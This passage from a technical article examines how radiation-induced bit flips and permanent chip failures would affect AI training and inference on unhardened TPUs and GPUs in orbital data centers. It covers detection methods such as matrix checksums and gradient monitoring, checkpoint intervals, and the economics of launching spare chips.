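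Errors in the last three or four layers did somewhat more damage than errors in earlier layers, probably because few layers remained to dampen them. *GoldenTransformer* (2025) reports that errors in early layers can do disproportionate damage in some settings. But its language-model test used GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, and flipped only fraction bits, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

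Huang and colleagues found that models recovered best with integers, followed by float16, float32 and bfloat16. Float16 has only five exponent bits, so flipping the highest one in the example weight gives 1,536 instead of 8 × 10³⁶. An 8-bit integer always stays within its range of 256 values. *BitFlipScope* (2025) argues instead that 8-bit weights amplify errors because each bit carries more of the value. That is true of the lowest bits, but the worst flips cause most of the damage, and they are far milder in integers.

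Models with integer weights can still fail badly. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials on a small 8-bit model, each of which randomly flipped 3 of every 10,000 weight bits, or roughly 200,000 bits. The model collapsed in 26 trials, and the researchers traced some of the collapses to a single bit. Error-correcting memory should let through far fewer flips, so the 5 percent failure rate doesn't predict how often models would fail in orbit.

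Tests that flip single bits in software may also underestimate the damage from real faults. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the logic gates of a data center GPU and found errors that changed several bits at once or affected neighboring calculations together. Google attributes most of the TPU's silent errors to arithmetic circuits and on-chip memory, so this concern applies to TPUs too.

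If silent errors in orbit did as much harm as the flips in Huang's tests, a TPU making 8.8 of them a year would turn one correct answer into a wrong one about every two years. That estimate is probably too optimistic. Google ran its transformer test only until the first error it counted as significant, so the 8.8 figure may already exclude many harmless flips.

### Why training forgives less

When a trained model answers a question, an error usually affects only that answer. The main exception is an error in data that stays in memory, such as a model weight, because it can affect every answer until the computer reloads that data.

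Each training step starts with the model predicting some text. The computer then calculates a loss, which measures how wrong the prediction was. A backward pass works out the gradient, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the loss. In a large job, many groups of chips hold copies of the same model and work on different text. They average their gradients, and every copy applies the same update.

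Suppose 1,000 copies of a model each calculate a gradient of 0.001 for some weight, but a flipped bit turns one of them into 10³⁰. The average becomes 10²⁷, and every copy receives it. Training systems limit such jumps with gradient clipping, which shrinks the whole gradient if it exceeds a set size. This protects the weights from the jump but also shrinks the correct contributions to almost nothing, so the step wastes the work of all 1,000 copies.

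In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) injected errors into matrix multiplications while training small language models on one GPU. Only flips in exponent bits had a measurable effect. Errors in the forward pass, where the model makes its prediction, rarely affected the final loss. Errors in the backward pass raised the size of the gradient from about 2 to as much as 10¹⁹, and sometimes to infinity.

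The damage depended strongly on how often errors occurred. After 1,000 steps without errors, the smallest model's loss was 4.30. It was 7.38 with errors in every step, 4.77 with errors in one step in ten, 4.33 with errors in one step in 100, and again 4.30 with errors in one step in 1,000.

Errors that barely disturb a model at first may do the most lasting harm. Xia and colleagues found that many forward-pass errors made the loss jump, but the effect then faded. Errors in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine how much weight the model gives each earlier word, barely moved the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end. An alarm that responds only to jumps in the loss would therefore miss some of the worst errors.

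The damage from real hardware faults also varies. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics* used hardware known to be faulty and found that the damage correlated strongly with training stability.

### Ten errors an hour

A single TPU makes few errors, but a large training job uses thousands of TPUs. Google estimates 8.8 silent errors and 3.4 uncorrectable memory errors per chip per year, and the table shows these rates multiplied by the number of chips.

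| Chips | Silent errors | Uncorrectable HBM errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.4 a day | 0.9 a day |
| 1,000 | 1 an hour | One every 2.6 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 an hour | 3.9 an hour |
| 100,000 | 100 an hour | 39 an hour |

At a plausible rate of 5 to 20 silent errors per chip per year, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have between 6 and 23 an hour. An uncorrectable memory error normally halts the job. Host crashes would halt it less often. With four TPUs to a host, the cluster's 2,500 hosts would together crash about once every five hours. Altogether, the job would stop about every 15 minutes.

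Silent errors would not stop the training job, but they could undo its progress. If each training step takes 10 seconds, 10 errors an hour means one every 36 steps. In longer runs by Altenbernd and colleagues, each injected fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. If every error did that much damage, the cluster would make almost no progress. Altenbernd and colleagues chose especially harmful bits and calculations, so the real loss would be much smaller. But even if only one error in ten were that harmful, the cluster would lose about a tenth of its work.

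### How this compares with data centers on Earth

Older training runs on Earth had far fewer interruptions per chip. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024 on 16,384 H100 GPUs. The job had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, according to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026). Altenbernd and colleagues attribute six of them to silent corruption. At the same overall rate per chip, a 10,000-chip cluster would have one interruption about every five hours. The orbital cluster would stop about 20 times as often.

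*Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* also cites a projection that a job on 131,072 GPUs would fail about every 14 minutes. A 10,000-chip cluster in orbit would therefore be interrupted about as often as a cluster 13 times its size on the ground.

Google already trains models despite similarly frequent interruptions. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes training on several groups of 8,960 TPUs, with hardware interruptions several times an hour. After a failure, the system continued on the remaining chips, losing tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more. It still spent 93.4 percent of its time computing. Four interruptions an hour in orbit might therefore be manageable if the satellites' links let the software reorganize the job as quickly.

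Silent errors would be much more common in orbit than on the ground. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents of silent corruption in 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. That is one incident per 220 GPU-years. A TPU in orbit would make nearly 2,000 silent errors in the same running time. The comparison is rough, because one incident on the ground can involve many wrong results from the same faulty chip.

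The causes also differ. Lei and colleagues traced every incident they detected to persistent hardware faults. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. When they repeated the calculation that had first raised an alarm, some chips got it wrong every time and others only about once in 100 million tries. Standard stress tests missed more than 60 percent of the defective chips.

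Data centers therefore concentrate on finding and removing bad chips. Meta (2025), for example, tests its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days. Such testing would do little against radiation, which causes random errors in healthy chips. Repeating a suspicious calculation works better, because a second particle is very unlikely to cause the same error.

During the Gemini 2.5 training run, Google's software repeated about 0.25 percent of steps because of suspected corruption, and 6 percent of those repeats confirmed a real hardware error. Confirmed errors therefore affected about one step in 6,700, compared with one in 36 for the orbital cluster. Repeating one step in 36 would take only about 3 percent of the computing time, but identifying which steps to repeat is harder.

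### Checking a matrix multiplication

Matrix multiplication makes up most of a model's arithmetic, and it can be checked with little computation. Suppose a chip multiplies a matrix A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by a matrix W, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct answer has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

To check this, the chip adds up the columns of A, which gives (4, 6), and multiplies that row by W:

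(4 × 5 + 6 × 7, 4 × 6 + 6 × 8) = (62, 72)

The columns of the answer should have the same totals, and they do, since 19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72. This works for matrices of any size because (uA)W = u(AW), where u is a row of ones.

Now suppose a particle flips one bit and turns the 22 into 30. The second column adds up to 80 instead of 72, so it contains an error of 8. A similar check on the rows gives expected totals of 41 and 93, but the first row now adds up to 49. The error must be where the first row meets the second column, and subtracting 8 from that entry corrects it.

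Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes 4,096³ multiplications. The column check adds only 4,096² more, or 0.02 percent, although adding up the columns and rereading the data also take time.

In bfloat16, rounding makes the two totals differ slightly even when nothing has gone wrong, so the software has to allow some difference and can miss small errors. Lei and colleagues added up the results before the chip rounded them from 32 bits to 16, which let them detect errors about 10,000 times smaller. TPUs also keep their running totals in 32 bits, so the same method should work on them. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) avoids rounding by using integers, so its checks can locate each error exactly and give its size.

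Huang and colleagues estimated that checking only about 31 percent of the matrix multiplication work would prevent 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy loss.

A checksum on a multiplication can't detect a weight that was already wrong beforehand, because both sides of the comparison use the wrong weight. To catch this, the computer could store a checksum of all the weights while they are known to be good and recalculate it regularly. A Trillium chip can read its 32 gigabytes of memory in about 20 milliseconds. Recalculating the checksum once a minute would take 0.03 percent of the chip's time, if it can add up the numbers as fast as it reads them.

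Matrix checksums also miss errors in other operations, such as normalization. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) describes experiments on faulty machines from a production data center. According to Altenbernd and colleagues, checksums mostly failed to detect the corruption in those experiments, which suggests that the faults were outside the matrix units.

### Repeating work and watching the gradients

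Running every calculation twice would catch nearly all one-time errors, but it would halve the computing a satellite gets from its limited power. Huang and colleagues tried repeating only the most vulnerable part, the calculation that produces the model's first word. This caught 82 percent of the harmful errors and made users wait 3.4 percent longer for that word.

To save memory, training systems often discard intermediate results and recalculate them in the backward pass, so the two versions can be compared without any extra recalculation. Lei and colleagues compared short fingerprints of them, which revealed 12 of the 18 incidents. Their whole system checked only a sample of the matrix multiplications, which kept the slowdown in training to 0.86 percent.

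Checking only a sample of a chip's work is much less useful in orbit. A faulty chip makes errors repeatedly, so a check that covers a tenth of its work will probably catch one eventually. A particle usually causes a single error, which the same check would miss nine times out of ten. A satellite would need to check every important multiplication, which slowed training by about 2 percent in Lei's tests.

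Software can also track the size of the weight updates and repeat any step in which that size jumps. Altenbernd and colleagues injected errors during 10,000 steps of training and found that this method brought the final loss back to its error-free level in all three models, while slowing training by 1 percent or less. Xia and colleagues measured a slowdown of 11 to 12 percent for a similar method, so the overhead seems to depend heavily on the setup.

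Xia and colleagues also found a way to make gradients less vulnerable to bit flips. A gradient of about one millionth (2⁻²⁰) is stored with the exponent 107, or 01101011 in binary. Flipping the fifth bit from the right changes a 0 to a 1 and multiplies the gradient by 65,536. If the system first multiplies all gradients by 2¹⁵, the exponent becomes 122, or 01111010. The same flip then changes a 1 to a 0 and makes the gradient 65,536 times smaller, so it adds almost nothing to the average. The system divides by 2¹⁵ before it updates the weights.

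This trick does not protect the highest exponent bit, which is still 0, so Xia and colleagues also recalculated queries and keys and checked for unusual jumps between layers. The combination slowed training by 1.7 to 6.8 percent and kept it close to normal even when they corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time.

### Saving work and voting

When a job stops, it restarts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and the other data that training needs. Frequent checkpoints take time, but with infrequent ones each failure destroys more work. A common approximation, published by John Young in 1974, gives the best interval:

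T = √(2 × C × M)

If C is the time it takes to save a checkpoint, T is the time between checkpoints, and M is the average time between failures, a job loses about C/T + T/(2M) of its time, not counting restarts. If saving takes 30 seconds and a failure occurs every 15 minutes, the best interval between checkpoints is just under four minutes, and the job loses about 26 percent of its time. With a failure every five hours, as on the ground, the best interval is longer and the loss is about 6 percent.

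If saving took one second, the loss in orbit would fall to about 5 percent. For the first Gemini models, Google kept several copies of the model's state in memory and recovered from an intact one, according to *Gemini* (2023). A satellite cluster could do the same if its laser links were fast enough. Li and colleagues point out that overheating also interrupts long AI jobs on satellites, so their software has to save its progress even without radiation errors.

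A checkpoint can contain a silent error. The software then must return to one saved before the error, so it should check the model before replacing an older checkpoint.

Running three copies of a calculation and taking the majority result uses about three times as much computing, but it might be worthwhile for small, critical tasks on the host or for a few answers that have to be right. The copies must give identical results when no error occurs, so they must make the same random choices and add numbers in the same order.

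Memory scrubbing, which regularly repairs flipped bits, would probably have prevented few of the uncorrectable errors in Google's test, since single particles seem to have caused most of them.

### Which defenses have faced radiation

Most of these defenses have faced only errors injected by software or faults in ground hardware.

| Defense | Reported cost | Most relevant test |
|---|---|---|
| Error correction in HBM | Extra memory for check bits | Google's proton beam |
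| Memory scrubbing | Regular memory reads | Spacecraft in orbit, such as SOHO |
| Checksums and fingerprints (Lei and colleagues) | About 1 to 2 percent | Faulty GPUs in real training jobs |
| Repeating suspicious steps (*Gemini 2.5*) | About 0.25 percent of steps | Real TPU training on the ground |
| First word twice (Huang and colleagues) | 3.4 percent longer wait for the first word | Injected errors |
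| Watching weight updates (Altenbernd and colleagues) | Up to 1 percent, or 11 to 12 percent in Xia's tests | Injected errors |
| Combined training checks (Xia and colleagues) | 1.7 to 6.8 percent | Injected errors |

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write that the effect of radiation errors on training and the value of such defenses need further study. Newer chips may reduce the overhead of these checks. Ironwood, the TPU generation after Trillium, can check its arithmetic while it runs a workload, according to ServeTheHome's *Google Ironwood TPU Swings for Reasoning Model Leadership at Hot Chips 2025* (2025).

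Google could test the software defenses in the same proton beam it used to test Trillium. At 10 rad a minute, one chip would make about 100 silent errors in just under three hours, enough to estimate roughly what share of them each check catches. The chip would absorb 1,700 rad, which is below the dose at which Trillium's memory began to show irregularities.

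## Can large orbital data centers rely on unhardened accelerators?

Ordinary accelerators can probably withstand the radiation dose in low orbit, but nobody has measured how many would fail permanently each year. Software can repeat a calculation that a particle has corrupted, but it can't repair a chip that has failed permanently. If 5 percent of the chips failed each year, about 77 percent would still work after five years. To have full capacity at that point, an operator would have to launch about 29 percent more chips. That looks affordable, but a failure rate two or three times higher could cancel the saving on electricity.

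### Why ordinary chips may be good enough

In the beam test, a TPU's memory withstood more than twice the radiation dose that Google expects over a five-year satellite life. *Orbital Satellite Operational Lifetime*, an unsigned and undated web analysis, also concludes that dose does not limit a satellite's useful life. It puts that life at five years, the figure that SpaceX and Starcloud give for their own satellites. Large data center operators write off their GPUs over a similar period.

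By then the chips would be out of date anyway. The same analysis expects a GPU to be three or four generations behind after seven years. If the work chips do per watt doubled every two and a half years, a new satellite would do four times as much work as a five-year-old one with the same solar power. The operator might want to replace the old satellite even if all its chips still worked.

Hardening would be worthwhile only if it slowed the chip very little. A fleet that lost 5 percent of its unhardened accelerators a year and had no spares would average 88 percent of its original capacity over five years. A hardened accelerator that never failed would match that only if it ran at least 88 percent as fast as the ordinary chip, for the same price and power. The hardened processors now on sale are about a thousand times slower than a TPU.

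### What could kill chips, or strand them

Operators on Earth keep about 5 percent of their GPUs as spares and replace failed units within three to five days, according to *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate*, from the same unsigned source. If 5 percent fail each year and each replacement takes four days, only about one GPU in 2,000 is out of service at any time. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call manual replacement "obviously impracticable in space" and suggest launching extra chips as the simplest solution.

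Heavy cosmic rays are the least understood threat, because Google tested Trillium only with protons. *Space Hardware Failure Rate Multiplier*, another page from the unsigned source, estimates that latch-up would destroy between 0.1 and 5 percent of GPUs a year and notes that no public data exist for Nvidia's H100. If another 4 percent a year failed for ordinary reasons, an operator would need 23 percent extra chips at the low estimate and 60 percent at the high one. A heavy-ion test could narrow the range before an operator builds a fleet.

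A solar storm poses a different danger because it reaches every satellite in a cluster at once. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Space AI Infrastructure* that a formation can move work away from satellites disabled by debris or space weather and replace only those. This is a good solution for debris but a weaker one for a storm, since all 81 satellites in Google's example fly within a kilometer of the cluster's center.

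Temporary errors during a storm would be tolerable, because pausing the whole cluster for a day would lose less than 0.3 percent of a year's work. Permanent damage would be much worse, because a storm that destroyed a third of the running chips would probably destroy a third of the running spares too. Switching the chips off would prevent latch-up, but the fastest solar protons can arrive within tens of minutes of a flare, so the satellites would need to do this automatically.

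Supporting parts may fail before the accelerators do. Google's beam test revealed little about the board's voltage regulators, and storage drives failed often in HPE's space station servers. The optical transceivers that Google proposes for its laser links are also commercial data center parts. Each link would use about 24 of them, so losing one would reduce the bandwidth by only 4 percent. However, a failed amplifier or pointing mechanism could disable the whole link.

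When a host fails, its four TPUs become unusable even if they are healthy. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of TPUs, 3 percent of hosts and 2 percent of satellites fail each year. After five years only 60 percent of the TPUs would still be usable, so having full capacity then would require launching about two-thirds more TPUs. Spare TPUs on the same board wouldn't help when the host fails, but a second host that could take over the board would.

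### How many spares would a fleet need?

If a fraction f of the chips fails each year, the fraction left after t years is (1 − f)ᵗ. Full capacity at the end therefore requires extra chips equal to

1 / (1 − f)ᵗ − 1

If f is 0.05 and t is 5, this gives 29 percent. The 5 percent is an assumption, and public data on permanent failures are scarce even for chips on Earth. *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate* gives a central estimate of about 4 percent a year. Meta's Llama 3 training run provides a rough check. Meta attributed 220 of its 419 unexpected interruptions to faulty GPUs or their memory, which is equivalent to about 9 percent of the GPUs per year. Some of those GPUs probably worked again after a reset, so the permanent failure rate would have been lower. These figures are for Nvidia chips, and TPUs may differ.

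*Space Hardware Failure Rate Multiplier* estimates that hardware in orbit fails at about 1.3 times the rate on Earth in a well-designed satellite and three to five times in a minimal one. The well-designed satellite has latch-up protection, 10 millimeters of aluminum shielding, tested parts, and chips that keep running through eclipses instead of cooling and reheating. The table compares the 5 percent assumption with the sums of the page's estimates for ordinary failures, temperature cycling, latch-up and soft errors.

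| Chips lost per year | Left after five years | Average capacity without spares | Extra chips for full capacity at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7% (optimistic estimate) | 87% | 93% | 15% |
| 5% (assumption) | 77% | 88% | 29% |
| 5.8% (central estimate) | 74% | 86% | 35% |
| 13.6% (pessimistic estimate) | 48% | 71% | 108% |

These estimates are guesses based on other guesses, especially for latch-up. Still, they suggest that 5 percent is a reasonable planning figure for a well-designed satellite, and that a poor design could need more than twice as many chips.

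The formula also gives only the average. Suppose a satellite needs 32 working TPUs and launches with 41, or 28 percent extra. Because failures vary by chance, about half of such satellites would have fewer than 32 working TPUs by the end of year five. Each satellite would need to launch with about 47 TPUs, or 47 percent extra, to be 95 percent likely to have enough. If all 81 satellites in a cluster shared their chips over fast links, about 31 percent extra would make the cluster as a whole 95 percent likely to have enough.

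Testing on the ground could reduce these numbers, because many failures happen early. *Orbital Satellite Operational Lifetime* cites research in which satellites failed less often after the first year or two. If chips followed the same curve, about half of the five-year losses would come in the first year. An operator that put the chips through the equivalent of a year's aging on the ground and discarded the failures would then need about 17 percent extra chips instead of 29 percent.

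### When spares are worth buying

An operator that doesn't need a fixed capacity can let the number of working chips fall. Each dead chip then wastes its share of the money spent on solar panels, radiators and launch, so spare chips are most valuable when these are expensive.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate the launch cost for a satellite like SpaceX's Starlink V2 Mini, which weighs 575 kilograms and generates an estimated 28 kilowatts. At the current launch price of $3,600 per kilogram, the cost spread over five years is $14,700 per kilowatt per year. At $200 per kilogram, which they think SpaceX could reach by the mid-2030s, it falls to $810. Electricity for a data center in the United States costs about $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt per year.

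The chips cost more than the electricity. Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure* gives a common estimate of $30,000 to $40,000 for an H100. At $35,000 for a 700-watt chip, a kilowatt of H100s costs $50,000, or $10,000 a year over five years. The next table combines chip and launch costs per kilowatt of working chips, assuming 5 percent fail each year.

| Plan | Launch at $3,600 per kg | Launch at $200 per kg |
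|---|---|---|
| No spares, average capacity of 88% | $28,000 a year | $12,300 a year |
| 29% spares, full capacity throughout | $27,600 a year | $13,700 a year |

Spares roughly break even at today's launch price and lose money at the lower one. The calculation omits the cost of building the satellite, which would make spares more attractive, and the weight of the spares, which would make them less attractive. Spares begin to pay for themselves when a satellite and its launch cost about $11,700 per kilowatt per year. That threshold is probably lower for Google, which designs its own chips and presumably pays less for each. Spares might be worthwhile at any launch price for a training job that needs a fixed number of chips.

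Launch prices matter more than chip survival, but survival could still decide whether orbital data centers are economical. If launch costs $200 per kilogram and there are no spares, raising annual chip losses from 5 percent to 13.6 percent would add about $3,000 per kilowatt per year, as much as the most expensive electricity in Google's comparison.

### More shielding, hardened parts or plain redundancy

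Extra shielding is a poor choice for a small satellite. An aluminum box 10 millimeters thick around a 50 by 50 by 20 centimeter server would weigh about 24 kilograms, or 17 kilograms per kilowatt if the server drew 1.4 kilowatts. The box alone would be too heavy for the target in SpaceX's 2026 filing for its stock offering. The *S-1/A* sets that target at more than 100 kilowatts of computing per metric ton, or less than 10 kilograms per kilowatt for the entire satellite.

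Large satellites need much less shielding mass per kilowatt because they have less surface area relative to their volume. According to Wang and colleagues, SpaceX has proposed a satellite with 120 kilowatts for computing, about the power of one dense rack of Nvidia GPUs. A 10-millimeter shield around a typical rack would weigh about 240 kilograms, or 2 kilograms per kilowatt. Doubling the thickness would still add little protection.

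Some companies are trying other materials. *NVIDIA Jetson in Lunar Orbit Signals Commercial GPUs Are Ready for Spaceflight*, from the analyst firm Futurum, describes a small Nvidia Jetson computer that flew in August 2024 inside a composite shield from Cosmic Shielding Corporation. Futurum concludes from this and later flights that commercial GPUs are ready for long missions. That conclusion extrapolates far beyond a computer that draws tens of watts at most, whose flight is little evidence of how an accelerator with stacks of HBM would fare.

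| Option | Mass | Cost | Performance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another 10 mm of aluminum | 24 kg for a small server, or 2 kg per kilowatt for a rack | For the small server, about $86,000 to launch now, or $4,800 at $200 per kg | Unchanged | Most cosmic rays pass through |
| Hardened host with ordinary TPUs | Little change | Expensive processor and new software | A slow host could leave the TPUs idle | TPUs can still latch up |
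| Hardened supervisor, power parts and latch-up cutoffs | Small | Moderate, since large parts stay ordinary | Nearly unchanged | The cutoff has to act before the chip burns |
| Hardened accelerator | More panels and radiators if it is less efficient | A new chip design for a small market | Has to keep about 88% of the speed | None on sale comes close to a TPU |
| 29% extra chips | Chips and boards, plus panels and radiators if all of them run | 29% more for chips | Full capacity for five years | Little help if one cause kills many chips |

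The best combination is probably ordinary accelerators with a small hardened supervisor, latch-up cutoffs and some redundancy. The supervisor could restart a crashed host and cut the power when the current jumps. It should also be able to deorbit the satellite even if every TPU has failed, so that a computing fault doesn't turn the satellite into debris. The Next Web mentions tripling all the hardware for majority voting, but that would be far too expensive for routine AI work.

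### What Nvidia, SpaceX and Starcloud plan to use

Nvidia (2026) announced the Space-1 Vera Rubin, a module for orbital data centers, in March 2026. The company promises up to 25 times the AI computing of an H100 but gives no radiation rating and said only that the module would be available "at a later date". Its smaller products for space are the Jetson Orin and the IGX Thor industrial computer. Chief executive Jensen Huang called Thor "radiation approved" in a speech quoted in Mobility Engineering Technology's *NVIDIA’s Space 1 Vera Rubin Brings Data Center Computing to Orbit*, but the quoted remark includes no dose or test standard and doesn't cover the much larger Vera Rubin chips.

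SpaceX wants to launch the latest AI processors and eventually to "design chips that are optimized for the space environment", which could mean anything from greater heat tolerance to full radiation hardening. Its near-term plan depends more on operations than on hardening. It plans to test hardware extensively on the ground to weed out early failures, then shift work to other satellites when something fails in orbit. SpaceX cites 99.9 percent average uptime for its Starlink internet satellites. That is good evidence that it can run a large fleet, but it doesn't measure how many processors failed permanently.

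Starcloud flew an ordinary data center GPU on its first satellite and appears to be making a similar choice for its second. Sacra describes Starcloud-2 as a commercial mission with a GPU cluster that will operate in a sun-synchronous orbit by 2027. In Nvidia's announcement, Starcloud's chief executive, Philip Johnston, spoke of "purpose-designed orbital data centers" but did not mention hardened chips. SoftwareSeni's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Space-1* attributes the choice to performance, arguing that current commercial GPUs are too much faster than hardened chips to give up.

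All three companies therefore seem to be starting with commercial chip designs, which makes sense while they are still learning which parts fail. None has published a permanent failure rate from orbit, so their choices are evidence of what they expect, not of how long the chips last.

### When might it pay?

Beals told NPR that he thinks it will take more than five years for computing in orbit to become cheaper than on Earth. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, expects orbital data centers to seem fairly normal in "a decade or so", according to Fortune. Google has not committed to building one, and Rojas reports that it has given no date for an operational system.

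SpaceX expects to begin deploying AI satellites as early as 2028. This is consistent with Beals, because a company can start deploying satellites long before they become the cheaper option. SpaceX writes that AI satellites in large numbers need a fully reusable Starship rocket "to be economically compelling", and warns investors that the project may never be commercially viable.

Carnegie Mellon engineer Brandon Lucia told NPR that upkeep in orbit has its "cost and complexity amplified by a factor of 10, maybe a factor of 100." That is reasonable for repairs, since fixing a single chip could require a servicing mission. But an operator can avoid repairs by launching spares or accepting lower capacity. If 5 percent of chips fail each year, replacing them on Earth for five years means buying about 25 percent extra. Keeping full capacity in orbit for the same period means launching 29 percent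 extra, which isn't many more chips, though the operator must also pay to launch them. Lucia's estimate seems too high for routine chip failures, but it could be right for a design flaw that disables every satellite of the same model.

Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, told Scientific American that large AI satellites would have more ways to fail, partly because of their elaborate cooling systems. He thinks even tiny failure rates would become large problems at scale. SpaceX's filing mentions constellations of up to a million satellites. If 1 percent of a million satellites failed each year, about 27 would fail every day. An operator could easily absorb the financial loss, but someone would still have to keep the dead satellites from hitting the others.

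### What the 2027 pair adds

Google's next two satellites will test whether chips on separate spacecraft can work together. Via Satellite's *Google Targets In-Space Computing With ‘Project Suncatcher’ Moonshot* (2025) describes plans to run AI models on TPUs in orbit and to use optical links for machine learning tasks split between the satellites. If those links are fast and reliable, a cluster can share spare chips between satellites, which makes redundancy more useful. Otherwise, each satellite has to carry enough spares of its own.

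Google could test recovery from a chip failure by switching off a TPU in the middle of a job and timing how long the other satellite takes to resume it. The mission would also be the transceivers' first long exposure to radiation in a working Suncatcher link. If a solar storm occurred during the mission, engineers could see whether both satellites malfunctioned at the same time.

The two satellites won't settle how often TPUs fail permanently in orbit. If each carries four TPUs, as the first one does, a year with no failures among the eight would rule out only failure rates above about 31 percent a year. Showing that the rate is below 5 percent would take about 60 chips running for a year without a failure. Google eventually wants dozens of TPUs on each satellite, so two or three full-size satellites could collect that evidence in a year.
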